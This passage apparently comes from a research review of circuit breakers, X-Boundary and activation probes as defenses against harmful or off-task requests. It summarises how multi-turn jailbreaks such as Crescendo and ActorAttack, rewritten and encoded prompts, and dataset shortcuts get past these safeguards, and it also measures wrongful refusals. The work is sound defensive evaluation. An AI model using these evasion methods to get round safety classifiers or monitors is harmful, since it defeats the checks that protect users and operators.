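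This result follows partly from the choice of conversations. In the circuit-breaker model, the tokens that the classifier labels harmful are the ones whose activations training has rerouted, and rerouted activations usually produce gibberish. An attack that produced a readable answer must have avoided most of the rerouting, so a low harmful share for the full conversation was almost guaranteed. The share was usually higher without the earlier turns, which is more informative because it suggests that the same words could have triggered the circuit breaker on their own. The original model, which had no circuit breaker, showed the same trend, so the defense did not create the effect.

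The classifiers are also probes, so the experiment tests how probes handle distribution shift. Their accuracy was near-perfect on single exchanges but lower in conversations of several turns. The probes that Google DeepMind built for Gemini also make errors on multi-turn inputs.

### Two controls

In a conversation, special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies, and the model might treat its own earlier replies as evidence that the topic is acceptable. To test whether this format matters, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message. The harmful shares were almost identical, and the circuit-breaker model still gave a harmful answer in four of the five cases.

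The text of the history therefore matters much more than its division into turns. Such an attack usually takes several turns, but a single long message can cause the same shift. The researchers do not consider the one-message version a practical attack because the attacker would also have to write the model's replies.

The second control tested whether the model's earlier replies were responsible. The researchers masked those replies so that they could not influence the activations of the final response, but kept the user's messages. In some conversations the harmful share rose, which means the model's own replies had been making the final response look harmless. In others it barely changed, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence there. The experiment covered only five conversations, too few to tell which pattern is more common.

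The researchers also replaced the history with a plain statement of the harmful goal, and the harmful share of the same response rose significantly in every case. The classifiers could therefore label these responses as harmful when the request was explicit. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that Crescendo works because its prompts contain little openly harmful content, so the model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless text.

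Evidence from another method supports the idea that a missing statement of intent matters more than the presence of earlier turns. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer models from flat refusals toward constructive alternatives, with a gate that uses the last token's activation to detect when a refusal is relevant. In one test, the gate activated in 89.5% of cases when a harmless exchange on a related topic came before an openly harmful request, compared with 93.0% without the exchange. One exchange is a mild test, but the result suggests that harmless context does little to hide an explicit request.

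### How strong the evidence is

The Microsoft analysis covers five conversations, one kind of attack, and two versions of one small model. All five attacks succeeded, so there are no failed attacks for comparison. If failed attacks showed the same decline in harmful tokens, the decline could not explain why other attacks succeed.

The evidence is also correlational. Changing the context changed both the activations and the classifier's labels, but the researchers did not change the activations directly. A stronger test would be to push the activations back toward the harmful region during a successful multi-turn attack and check whether the circuit breaker then triggers.

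It is also unclear what the classifiers learned. Their labels record which training set a token came from, and the two sets may differ in style or subject as well as harmfulness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may be responding to some other difference between conversations and single exchanges. The reported accuracy may also be too high, because the paper describes splitting the tokens at random, so tokens from one answer could appear in both the training and test data.

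The paper's plots are weaker evidence than its token counts. The researchers reduced each activation from 4,096 numbers to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. For the original model, those two directions capture only 6.7% of the variance, and even the single-turn harmful and harmless examples overlap heavily. The separation is much clearer for the circuit-breaker model, as expected after training that pushes harmful activations away. The plots also use the last layer of one model and a middle layer of the other, so they are not directly comparable.

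The attack success rates and the earlier human tests both support the finding that circuit breakers are weak against gradual conversations, even without this analysis. The explanation in terms of activations is plausible but much less certain.

### X-Boundary: training on harder examples

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found that adding harmful answers from multi-turn attacks to the circuit breaker set protects against attacks but makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. Their explanation is that the activations for borderline requests, such as a question about the health effects of an illegal drug, lie close to those for harmful ones, so rerouting disrupts both.

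X-Boundary adds two sets of examples to the training data. The first contains harmful answers that another language model gave under ActorAttack. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) explains that the attacker approaches the goal through fictional characters connected to it and holds back the harmful content until late in the conversation. The second set contains borderline harmless questions with helpful answers, up to 500 depending on the model, and is added to the ordinary conversations and refusals in the retain set.

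The method keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third:

separation loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of refusal activation and borderline activation)

Like the rerouting loss, this loss falls to zero once the two activations, here those of refusals and borderline harmless examples, are orthogonal. Since the retain set preserves refusals, Lu and colleagues expect most rerouted harmful activations to settle near those of refusals, so they use refusals in this loss instead of harmful answers. Pushing refusals away from borderline harmless examples should therefore separate harmful requests from borderline ones too.

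The researchers added the changes one at a time to measure the effect of each. For each model, the table gives the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks and the average rate of wrongful refusals on four sets of harmless prompts. The attacks are ActorAttack, Crescendo and RedQueen, which disguises a harmful request as an effort to prevent harm.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
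|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% / 9.4% | 59.2% / 8.2% | 53.2% / 12.1% |
| Single-turn harmful examples | 19.8% / 17.1% | 34.8% / 12.4% | 31.3% / 24.5% |
| Plus answers from multi-turn attacks | 9.0% / 34.8% | 11.0% / 31.0% | 12.8% / 45.6% |
| Plus borderline harmless examples | 8.5% / 19.8% | 12.8% / 19.4% | 19.2% / 28.2% |
| Plus separation loss (X-Boundary) | 9.2% / 14.8% | 13.7% / 11.9% | 14.5% / 19.8% |

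The training in the second row is close to the original circuit-breaker recipe. It cut multi-turn attack success by 40% to 50%, a much larger benefit than Microsoft measured. On Llama-3, Crescendo succeeded 18% of the time after this training, compared with 54.2% in Microsoft's tests. The two groups used different attacker models, judges and requests, and these rates depend heavily on how capable and persistent the attacker is.

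Training on answers from multi-turn attacks accounts for most of the remaining gain in safety, but it makes wrongful refusals roughly double or more. Adding the borderline examples and the separation loss then removes most of these extra refusals. The difference is larger on Qwen2.5-14B, where circuit breakers trained with multi-turn data wrongly refused 47.8% of the harmless prompts and X-Boundary refused 7.8%. Both methods gave similar protection against attacks. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed.

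ActorAttack is a weak test of distribution shift because the training examples came from the same attack. Crescendo and RedQueen are better tests because they were not in the training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the multi-turn data reduced Crescendo's success rate from 30% to 12% and RedQueen's from 11.5% to 5.5%, so some of the protection carried over to new attacks. One of the four refusal tests is also a weak test of distribution shift, because its prompts come from the same source as the borderline training examples.

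It is also unclear what the model learned from the multi-turn data. According to an appendix, the harmful answers were paired with single-turn versions of the requests. If so, the model was never trained on a complete attack conversation. The improvement may then come from training on the content of the answers that such attacks produce, rather than from learning to track harm across turns.

The defenses worked less well on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On a version of Llama-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, circuit breakers with multi-turn data reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, and that of plain harmful requests only from 55.4% to 52.8%. X-Boundary reduced ActorAttack's success rate much further, to 34%. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organize their activations differently.

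### Tests by other researchers

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *MultiBreak*, with 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns covering 2,665 harmful goals. On Llama-3.1-8B, X-Boundary reduced attack success from 62.1% to 18.1%, and another defense designed for conversations reduced it to 24.0%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged whether the attacks succeeded. Its verdicts on the undefended model agreed with human ones 92.6% of the time.

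The scripts fix the user's messages in advance, so these attacks cannot adapt to a refusal or a garbled reply. Song and colleagues also kept only scripts that had often worked against undefended models, which raises the success rate measured without a defense. Each script was tried only once. On the undefended model, allowing ten attempts raised success from 68.2% to 93.8% in the main test. The researchers do not report repeated attempts against X-Boundary, but an attacker who tried repeatedly would probably succeed more than 18.1% of the time.

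With either defense in place, successful attacks were most common for risky professional advice (such as medical or financial), adult content and harmful speech, and least common for weapons, fraud and breaking into computers. This resembles the result on single-turn requests, where a circuit breaker's protection depended on the kinds of harm in its training data.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, got a less favorable result when they retrained X-Boundary on 400 single-turn examples and no multi-turn data. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B against seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to the model's replies. The attacks' success rates ranged from 45% to 89% and averaged 60.9%, no better than the 59.9% listed for the undefended model. The undefended figures may be wrong, because the paper lists the same seven numbers for a different model, presumably through a copying error.

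This result suggests that, without suitable training data, X-Boundary's losses offer little protection against multi-turn attacks. But it does not isolate the effect of multi-turn examples, because the training set was also small and came from different sources. In Lu and colleagues' tests, single-turn data alone had reduced attack success substantially.

Some defenses may not need multi-turn data. Li, Li and colleagues used the same 400 examples for their own method, which adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens instead of rerouting activations. With this method, the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 27.1%. Wrongful refusals again rose, from 5.5% to 17.2% on a set of safe prompts that sound harmful.

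### Harmless conversations

All four refusal tests in the X-Boundary paper use single prompts about sensitive topics, so they don't measure whether the model will keep helping a nurse, a novelist or a history student who discusses such a topic for an hour. If context can make harmful answers look harmless, it may also do the reverse, and single-prompt tests would miss this. MultiBreak contains only attacks, so it can't test for this either.

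Informal reports from human testers in the 2024 study suggest that the original circuit breakers disrupt ordinary conversations. One tester told Li, Han and colleagues that even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. Another reported that a single garbled reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. This is plausible because the garbled text becomes part of the context for every later turn. A false alarm can therefore do much more harm in a long conversation than in a single exchange.

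*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has since introduced a suitable test, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, to measure wrongful refusals over many turns. People checked the replies by hand. In the 20-turn evaluation, three of the four models tested generally gave full refusals at rates similar to or slightly below those in other tests with context, while the fourth model's rate rose sharply. None of the four was a circuit-breaker model. Testing X-Boundary on these scenarios would show whether the separation it learned from single borderline questions still holds late in a conversation.

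## Keeping a model to its task when requests are unfamiliar

Companies often deploy a language model for one purpose, such as answering questions about a product, and want it to refuse everything else. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not achieve this. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested models on requests outside an assistant's assigned job and found that none of the models refused reliably.

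*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares circuit breakers and probes with three standard ways of restricting a model to its task. The requests in the study are harmless, but it still measures how well each method handles distribution shift, because the researchers trained each one on a few kinds of off-task request and tested it on others. They used the same design for all the methods.

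### The design

The study uses ten kinds of request. Seven can serve either as the permitted task or as training examples to reject: classifying sentiment, detecting toxic language, summarizing, filling gaps in text, writing stories, continuing dialogues, and working out the result of a described function. The other three are question answering, math word problems, and miscellaneous requests such as recipes. These appear only in the tests, except in one experiment that also trains on math.

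In a typical run, the researchers trained a model on 2,048 in-scope requests and 2,048 off-task requests, with the off-task requests split evenly among the kinds to be rejected. They then tested it on 256 new requests of each kind. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and IBM's Granite-7B, but ran many of the detailed experiments only on Mistral.

The simplest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction to answer only in-scope requests and give a fixed refusal to the rest. All the other methods include this prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to answer in-scope requests correctly and give the fixed refusal to the rest. Preference learning uses the same two replies, but trains the model to favor the right one for each request over the other.

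The circuit breakers apply the rerouting loss to off-task requests and keep the activations for in-scope requests close to their original values. The probe averages a request's activations over all its tokens at each layer, joins the averages, and passes them to a small neural network. If the probe rejects a request, the model never answers it. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model first and then applying circuit breakers.

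The researchers counted rejections by searching for refusal words at the start of each reply and, for circuit breakers, also for repeated text. They read 90 outputs by hand and found that this method had misclassified one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

The main published comparison uses Mistral in two setups. In the language setup, six language tasks are in scope, and training includes math and function problems as requests to reject. The unfamiliar requests are question answering and miscellaneous requests. In the math setup, math and function problems are in scope, and training includes four language tasks as requests to reject. The unfamiliar requests are the same as in the language setup, plus stories and dialogues. Each table cell gives the language setup first and the math setup second.

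| Method | In-scope accepted | Familiar off-task rejected | Unfamiliar off-task rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 90% / 84% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 99% / 100% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference learning | 99% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 90% / 84% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 93% / 74% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
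| Probe | 81% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Every trained method did well on the kinds of request it had seen, so a test limited to those would have shown almost no difference between the methods. On unfamiliar requests, the probe and the circuit breakers did clearly better than the others. Fine-tuning in the language setup did worse than the system prompt alone, and may have taught the model to answer anything that looked like a language task.

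Circuit breakers accepted exactly as many in-scope requests as the system prompt did, and their answers were no better. This is expected, because the training preserves the original model's behavior on in-scope requests, including its mistakes. Fine-tuned models scored much higher on the tasks, but they had trained on the correct answers, and that gain is separate from rejecting off-task requests.

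The system prompt's poor results may understate what prompting can do. *OffTopicEval* reports substantially better refusals from two methods that change only the prompt.

### More kinds of rejected example

An earlier version of the study, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), lists results for each kind of request as the training examples become more diverse. The table shows the average share of question answering, math and miscellaneous requests that Mistral rejected. None of these kinds appeared in training. The number before each arrow is the result after training Mistral to reject one kind of request, and the number after it is the result after training it to reject six.

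| Method | Sentiment in scope | Summarizing in scope | Function problems in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (no training) | 52% | 31% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 39% → 68% | 49% → 89% | 9% → 21% |
| Preference learning | 82% → 98% | 92% → 98% | 35% → 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 74% → 66% | 99% → 99% | 93% → 43% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 94% → 99% | 21% → 100% | 85% → 100% |
| Probe | 28% → 100% | 97% → 99% | 89% → 99% |

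When the training examples included only one kind of request to reject, circuit breakers were the most consistent method. The probe did very well on two tasks and badly on the third. More diverse examples helped every method except circuit breakers. With them, the probe rejected almost all unfamiliar requests, but it also wrongly rejected 21% of sentiment requests and 23% of summarizing requests, far above the 1% false-alarm rate common in tests of harm probes.

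The drop for circuit breakers trained on six kinds of request looks more like failed training than an effect of diversity. With sentiment in scope, the model rejected only 0.4% of summarizing requests, the same as with the system prompt alone, even though summarizing requests were among its training examples. It rejected 99% of unfamiliar requests when trained on five kinds, and again when trained on all six with half as many examples. Yunis and colleagues report that small changes in the number of training steps could make performance fluctuate wildly, and that the best layers to target differed between models.

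The combination's near-perfect results at six kinds are also fragile. In a separate set of results for the same sentiment setup, with the same number of examples, the combined model rejected 12% of unfamiliar requests instead of 99%, and fine-tuning alone rejected 1% instead of 68%. A developer who trained one such model and tested it once could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the method.

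The published paper recommends fine-tuning or a probe when diverse examples are available, and finds that circuit breakers do comparatively well without such examples. The Mistral figures above give little support for recommending fine-tuning, since preference learning and the probe both rejected more of the unfamiliar requests. The case for fine-tuning is stronger on Granite.

### Requests close to the permitted task

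Most off-task requests in the study are easy to tell apart from the permitted task. In a harder test, the model was permitted only one sentiment task, and the rejected training examples included no other sentiment tasks. Circuit breakers on Mistral rejected 95% of the other sentiment tasks, the probe 91%, preference learning 78% and fine-tuning 7%. When the permitted task was one kind of summarizing, circuit breakers rejected only 54% of the other summarizing tasks, while the probe rejected all of them.

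The researchers also tried the reverse, using other summarizing tasks as the only training examples to reject. Circuit breakers learned to reject those tasks, but they rejected only 33% of question answering, math and miscellaneous requests, compared with 31% for the system prompt alone. Preference learning rejected 91% and the probe 99%. Circuit breakers hardly generalized in this case, although the earlier version of the study lists generalizing from very narrow examples as a distinctive strength of the method.

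### Rewritten and adversarial prompts

The earlier version also tests inputs designed to get an off-task request accepted. The table gives the average rejection rate for the same three unfamiliar kinds of request, with summarizing in scope and six kinds of rejected request in training. Each cell lists Mistral's rate first and Granite's second. The table omits the fine-tuned Mistral model because, in the run used here, it rejected almost nothing even without an attack.

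| Kind of input | Circuit breakers | Fine-tuning | Combination | Preference learning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instruction | 100% / 41% | – / 99% | 100% / 77% | 83% / 69% | 99% / 99% |
| Example of a similar request being answered | 63% / 34% | – / 36% | 73% / 70% | 30% / 12% | 100% / 99% |
| In-scope exchange placed first | 100% / 10% | – / 91% | 96% / 93% | 95% / 28% | 18% / 0% |
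| Opening words of agreement supplied | 100% / 39% | – / 100% | 100% / 82% | 98% / 64% | 99% / 99% |

Circuit breakers look like one of the best methods on Mistral, but on Granite they did much worse than fine-tuning on three of the four inputs. Yunis and colleagues conclude from the Mistral results that circuit breakers are more robust to adversarial prompts than most alternatives, but their Granite results suggest that this advantage depends heavily on the model.

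The probe probably fails after an in-scope exchange because it averages activations over the whole conversation, so a news article and its summary can outweigh a short math problem that follows. The probe was also trained only on single requests.

Circuit breakers on Mistral worked well on the same inputs, although circuit breakers trained against harm did badly against gradual multi-turn attacks. One likely reason for the difference is that the user here makes the off-task request openly, after a single exchange, instead of building up to it in small steps.

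Encoding requests as strings of letters and digits brought rejections close to zero for nearly every method except the probe. But the models mostly gave generic or invalid replies, so they did not do the off-task work either. The probe on Mistral rejected every encoded request, including the in-scope ones, so it was reacting to the format.

An automated search that repeatedly reworded requests was the most effective attack. When Mistral's allowed task was summarizing or function problems, it rejected 0% to 20% of unfamiliar requests under this attack with circuit breakers, preference learning or the combination. The test used only ten requests of each kind and counted any reply without a detected rejection as a successful attack, even if the reply was useless. The probe's figures for this attack are identical to its figures for contradictory instructions, so they probably don't come from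 a separate test.

### Does moving activations explain the difference?

Fine-tuning applies its loss only to the words of the reply. Training can reduce that loss by changing the activations at the last few tokens of the request, just before the refusal begins. Rerouting applies its loss to the activations, so training changes them throughout the request. Unfamiliar wording might avoid a change at the end of the request more easily than one spread across all of it.

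Yunis and colleagues suggest that rerouting gets harder to train as the rejected examples become more varied, which would fit the failed runs. A refusal text, by contrast, gives the model the same simple target for every off-task request.

The researchers compared the activations of the original and trained versions of Mistral, token by token and layer by layer. Fine-tuning and preference learning mainly changed activations near the end of the request, while circuit breakers changed activations throughout it. The circuit breakers' effect was much smaller on unfamiliar requests, but still larger than that of the other two methods.

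This confirms that the methods change different activations, but not that the difference explains the rejection rates. Preference learning also changed activations only at the end of the request, yet with diverse examples it rejected 98% of unfamiliar requests on two of the three tasks, so generalization doesn't require a broad change. A more direct test would be to restore the original activations at the earlier tokens and check whether a circuit-breaker model still rejects the request.

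### From off-task requests to harmful ones

A scoped model should accept a small set of requests and reject everything else. Yunis and colleagues point out that safety refusal is usually the reverse, with far more requests to accept than to reject. A scoped model can therefore reach a high rejection rate on unfamiliar requests by rejecting anything unlike its in-scope examples, but a harm defense that did the same would block harmless questions merely because their topics were new.

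The study cannot show how often that would happen, because its unfamiliar test requests were all ones a model should reject, while its in-scope test requests came from the same datasets as the training ones. The probe's frequent scores of 91% to 100% therefore don't tell us how many unfamiliar harmful requests a probe would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Off-task requests may also be easier to recognize than harmful ones. Each task in the main collection has its own written instruction, so a method could learn the typical wording of the permitted task. By contrast, a harmful chemistry question can have the same format and much of the same vocabulary as a homework question.

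Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers on harmful answers. Yunis and colleagues instead defined the loss on the requests themselves, so their adversarial results provide little evidence about whether harmful answers produce similar activations regardless of the prompt.

The problems with training and pooling are more likely to carry over to harm defenses, since they don't depend on what counts as unacceptable. Training can fail to produce rerouting in a harm defense too, and a developer can detect this by testing the trained model on the kinds of examples it was trained on. Diverse rejected examples would probably also help a harm defense, but it would need equally diverse harmless examples to keep false alarms down.

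## Probes for malicious prompts, tested on datasets they have not seen

Developers of harm probes rarely have a natural collection of prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless, so they usually take harmful examples from a benchmark of dangerous requests and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. A probe trained on both can learn to distinguish the datasets by style instead of detecting harm. A fair test therefore needs harmful and harmless prompts from sources the probe has not seen.

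### High accuracy that did not transfer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 examples from any dataset. The researchers then tested the probes on other prompts from the same sources and on three new datasets. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models. For a harmful dataset, accuracy is the share of prompts the probe detected as harmful.

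| Test prompts | Trained on BeaverTailsEval | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 99.2% to 100% | 98.8% to 99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2% to 87.6% | 89.0% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5% to 30.5% | 0% to 7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1% to 43.4% | 0.4% to 15.2% |

Probes that looked almost perfect on familiar data missed most of the harmful requests from new datasets, and in one case all of them. Probes on larger models caught fewer of these requests than probes on smaller ones, both for Llama-3.1 (70B versus 8B) and for Gemma-3 (27B versus 4B).

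A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain these results. On six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones, so it did worse than flagging the same number of prompts at random.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. To test how accurately such patterns alone could identify harmful prompts, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which do not use a language model's activations. These classifiers count how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in the harmful and harmless training examples, then label a new prompt by adding up the evidence from its words. On familiar data, their accuracy was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%.

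This shows that the test on familiar data was so easy that a classifier could pass it without recognizing harm. The probes may not have relied on the same words, though, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. Results from different layers also suggest that the probes used simple cues. On three models, probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were right 94% to 98% of the time on familiar data. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught only 23% to 46% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench.

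### Harmless requests with the same grammar

For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should not flag these, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them.

GPT-4o then paraphrased some of the harmless versions, keeping their meaning but changing their structure and phrasing. The probes flagged between 0% and 17% of the paraphrases, compared with 64% to 79% before. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of requests in a harmful dataset. They also found that the probes depended on trigger words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill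 a Python process (a running program).

The rewriting test probably exaggerates the problem. The published percentages match counts over whole datasets (24.5%, for example, is 49 of 200 requests), so most of the rewritten requests were apparently near-copies of the probe's training examples. GPT-4o also had instructions to use replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, which made some of the requests rather odd.

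The recovery after paraphrasing is also ambiguous, because these probes labeled most unfamiliar text harmless, even when it was harmful, and a paraphrase is unfamiliar text. Paraphrasing the harmful requests too would be a useful control. If the probes labeled those harmless as well, the apparent recovery would only reflect a tendency to give that label to anything unlike the harmful training examples.

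When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, they answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. But asking changes the activations, which is why some probe developers add a classification question to the end of each input. The result therefore doesn't prove that the information needed to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones is available while a model simply reads a request.

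### Is the training data to blame?

Each of these probes was trained on one harmless source and one harmful source, so the failures may come from the training examples rather than the activations. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do almost perfectly on familiar data and miss nearly everything in AdvBench and HarmBench, which is the pattern in the table. This shortcut could also explain some of the false alarms on XSTest, whose prompts are mostly questions.

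*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows that final punctuation alone can distinguish AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions. Every AdvBench request ends with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca instruction ends with punctuation, so a classifier that looks only at the end of the prompt reaches an AUROC above 0.99. The HarmBench requests in the study have no final punctuation, so a probe that had learned this cue would miss them all.

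Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation before fitting a linear probe on only 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. Across 12 versions of small models, the average AUROC was 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, with Alpaca as the harmless comparison. With XSTest as the comparison, the averages rose to 0.979 and 0.975. A probe trained on one harmful source and one harmless source can thus rank unfamiliar requests well, once the developer has removed an obvious cue.

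These results look much better than those of Wang and colleagues partly because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same probes caught about 80% of harmful requests on average, including ones from AdvBench. A simpler way of fitting the direction lowered the average AUROC only from 0.982 to 0.975, but lowered the detection rate from about 80% to 71%.

The direction a probe finds also depends on how the developer combines activations across tokens. In the same layer of four models, taking the maximum over all tokens gave a direction about 73 degrees from the one found using only the last token. Both directions separated harmful from harmless requests well. A good score therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the feature the model uses to recognize harm, and two probes with equal scores on familiar data may behave differently on new data.

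### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test keeps each test dataset entirely out of training, so a probe can't score well by learning that dataset's style. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the prompts from all the datasets and splits them at random, so for every test prompt, the training data contains similar prompts from the same dataset.

Fomin compared the two methods on about 105,000 prompts from 17 sources. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. These are the AUROCs for linear probes on four models.

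| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes had nearly perfect and about equal scores in cross-validation. Their scores were about 8 to 17 points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing, with large differences between the models.

Fomin calculated the AUROCs in the right-hand column by pooling the scores from all the held-out datasets, because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless and AUROC requires both kinds of prompt. Each dataset's scores came from a different probe, and the probes may not share a scale, so pooling could lower the AUROC even if each probe ranked its own test prompts well. On Llama-3.1-8B, the separate AUROCs for the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

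The averages don't show how unpredictable the failures were. At its default threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although it was trained on 16 other sources each time. It wrongly flagged 17% of messages in a collection of corporate emails but only 0.4% of prompts in Dolly. It caught 99% of one set of attacks on software agents, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Reading a different token raised detection on HarmBench to 65% but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of malicious emails. Training on more varied data had not solved the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

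Even this test can be too easy when two datasets are alike. AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in activation space, and a probe tested on one has normally trained on the other. When Fomin held out both at once, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. This weakens the evidence from Llorente-Saguer, whose probes trained on AdvBench and were tested on HarmBench.

Probes still had advantages over text classifiers. With thresholds set to give a 3% false alarm rate on the held-out harmless datasets, the Llama probe caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of instructions hidden in documents, compared with 29% and 27% for Llama Guard. But Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests, while the probe caught only 64%.

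### Do dataset shortcuts cause the gap?

A dataset shortcut is a feature that helps a probe only because of the datasets it was trained on. Activations contain plenty of information that a probe could use this way. In Fomin's study, a linear classifier on the Llama model's activations identified which of the 18 original datasets a prompt came from with 89% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing.

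To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of mostly zeros. Each entry in the list ideally corresponds to one recognizable concept. A linear probe on this list gives every entry a weight, and Fomin measured how stable the weight was:

retention = weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets included

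The calculation is repeated for every dataset, and an entry's retention is the lowest result. If an entry has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but 0.1 when the corporate emails are left out, the result for that dataset is 0.05, and most of the entry's apparent value came from those emails. Of the 50 entries with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5 and were counted as shortcuts. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.3 would reduce the share of shortcuts to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 would increase the share to 56%.

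Removing these 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the poor transfer, and suggests that other features carry much the same information as the ones removed.

Another experiment supports that explanation. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets, and accuracy on held-out data fell by 1.75 points, though the change ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that distinguish datasets apparently also carry some information about harm, so a developer can't simply delete them. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training against a classifier that identifies them, but none improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

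Part of the gap may come from new kinds of attack rather than shortcuts, since a held-out dataset often differs from the training data in both attack type and style. A probe trained without any attempts to extract a password may miss one even if it doesn't rely on style at all. Leave-one-dataset-out tests measure how badly a probe transfers, but they can't separate these causes.

### Matched pairs on the same topic

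Another approach is to make the harmful and harmless examples as similar as possible. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that on several public safety datasets a probe was already close to its best score after 32 labeled examples, often because the label can be predicted from the words alone. They built harder datasets from pairs that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing passable banknotes at home and the harmless one is about printing stage money. For jailbreaks, they put both requests inside the same wrapper, so detecting the wrapper doesn't help a probe tell them apart.

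*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used a similar idea to test probes trained on ordinary data. Each of its 450 pairs has one request for harmful help and one for legitimate work on the same topic. For example, a request to analyze a malicious program during an authorized investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for an attack. Language models wrote the candidate requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled them by hand.

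The main probe is adapted from Llorente-Saguer's and was again trained on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests scored above it, then left both the probe and the threshold unchanged. The broad test in the table compares the remaining AdvBench requests with XSTest. The other columns show results on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

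| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% |

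At the original threshold, the probes caught nearly all the harmful requests, but they did so by blocking most requests on sensitive topics. Results were similar on the three other sets of pairs, where the probes blocked 47% to 100% of legitimate requests.

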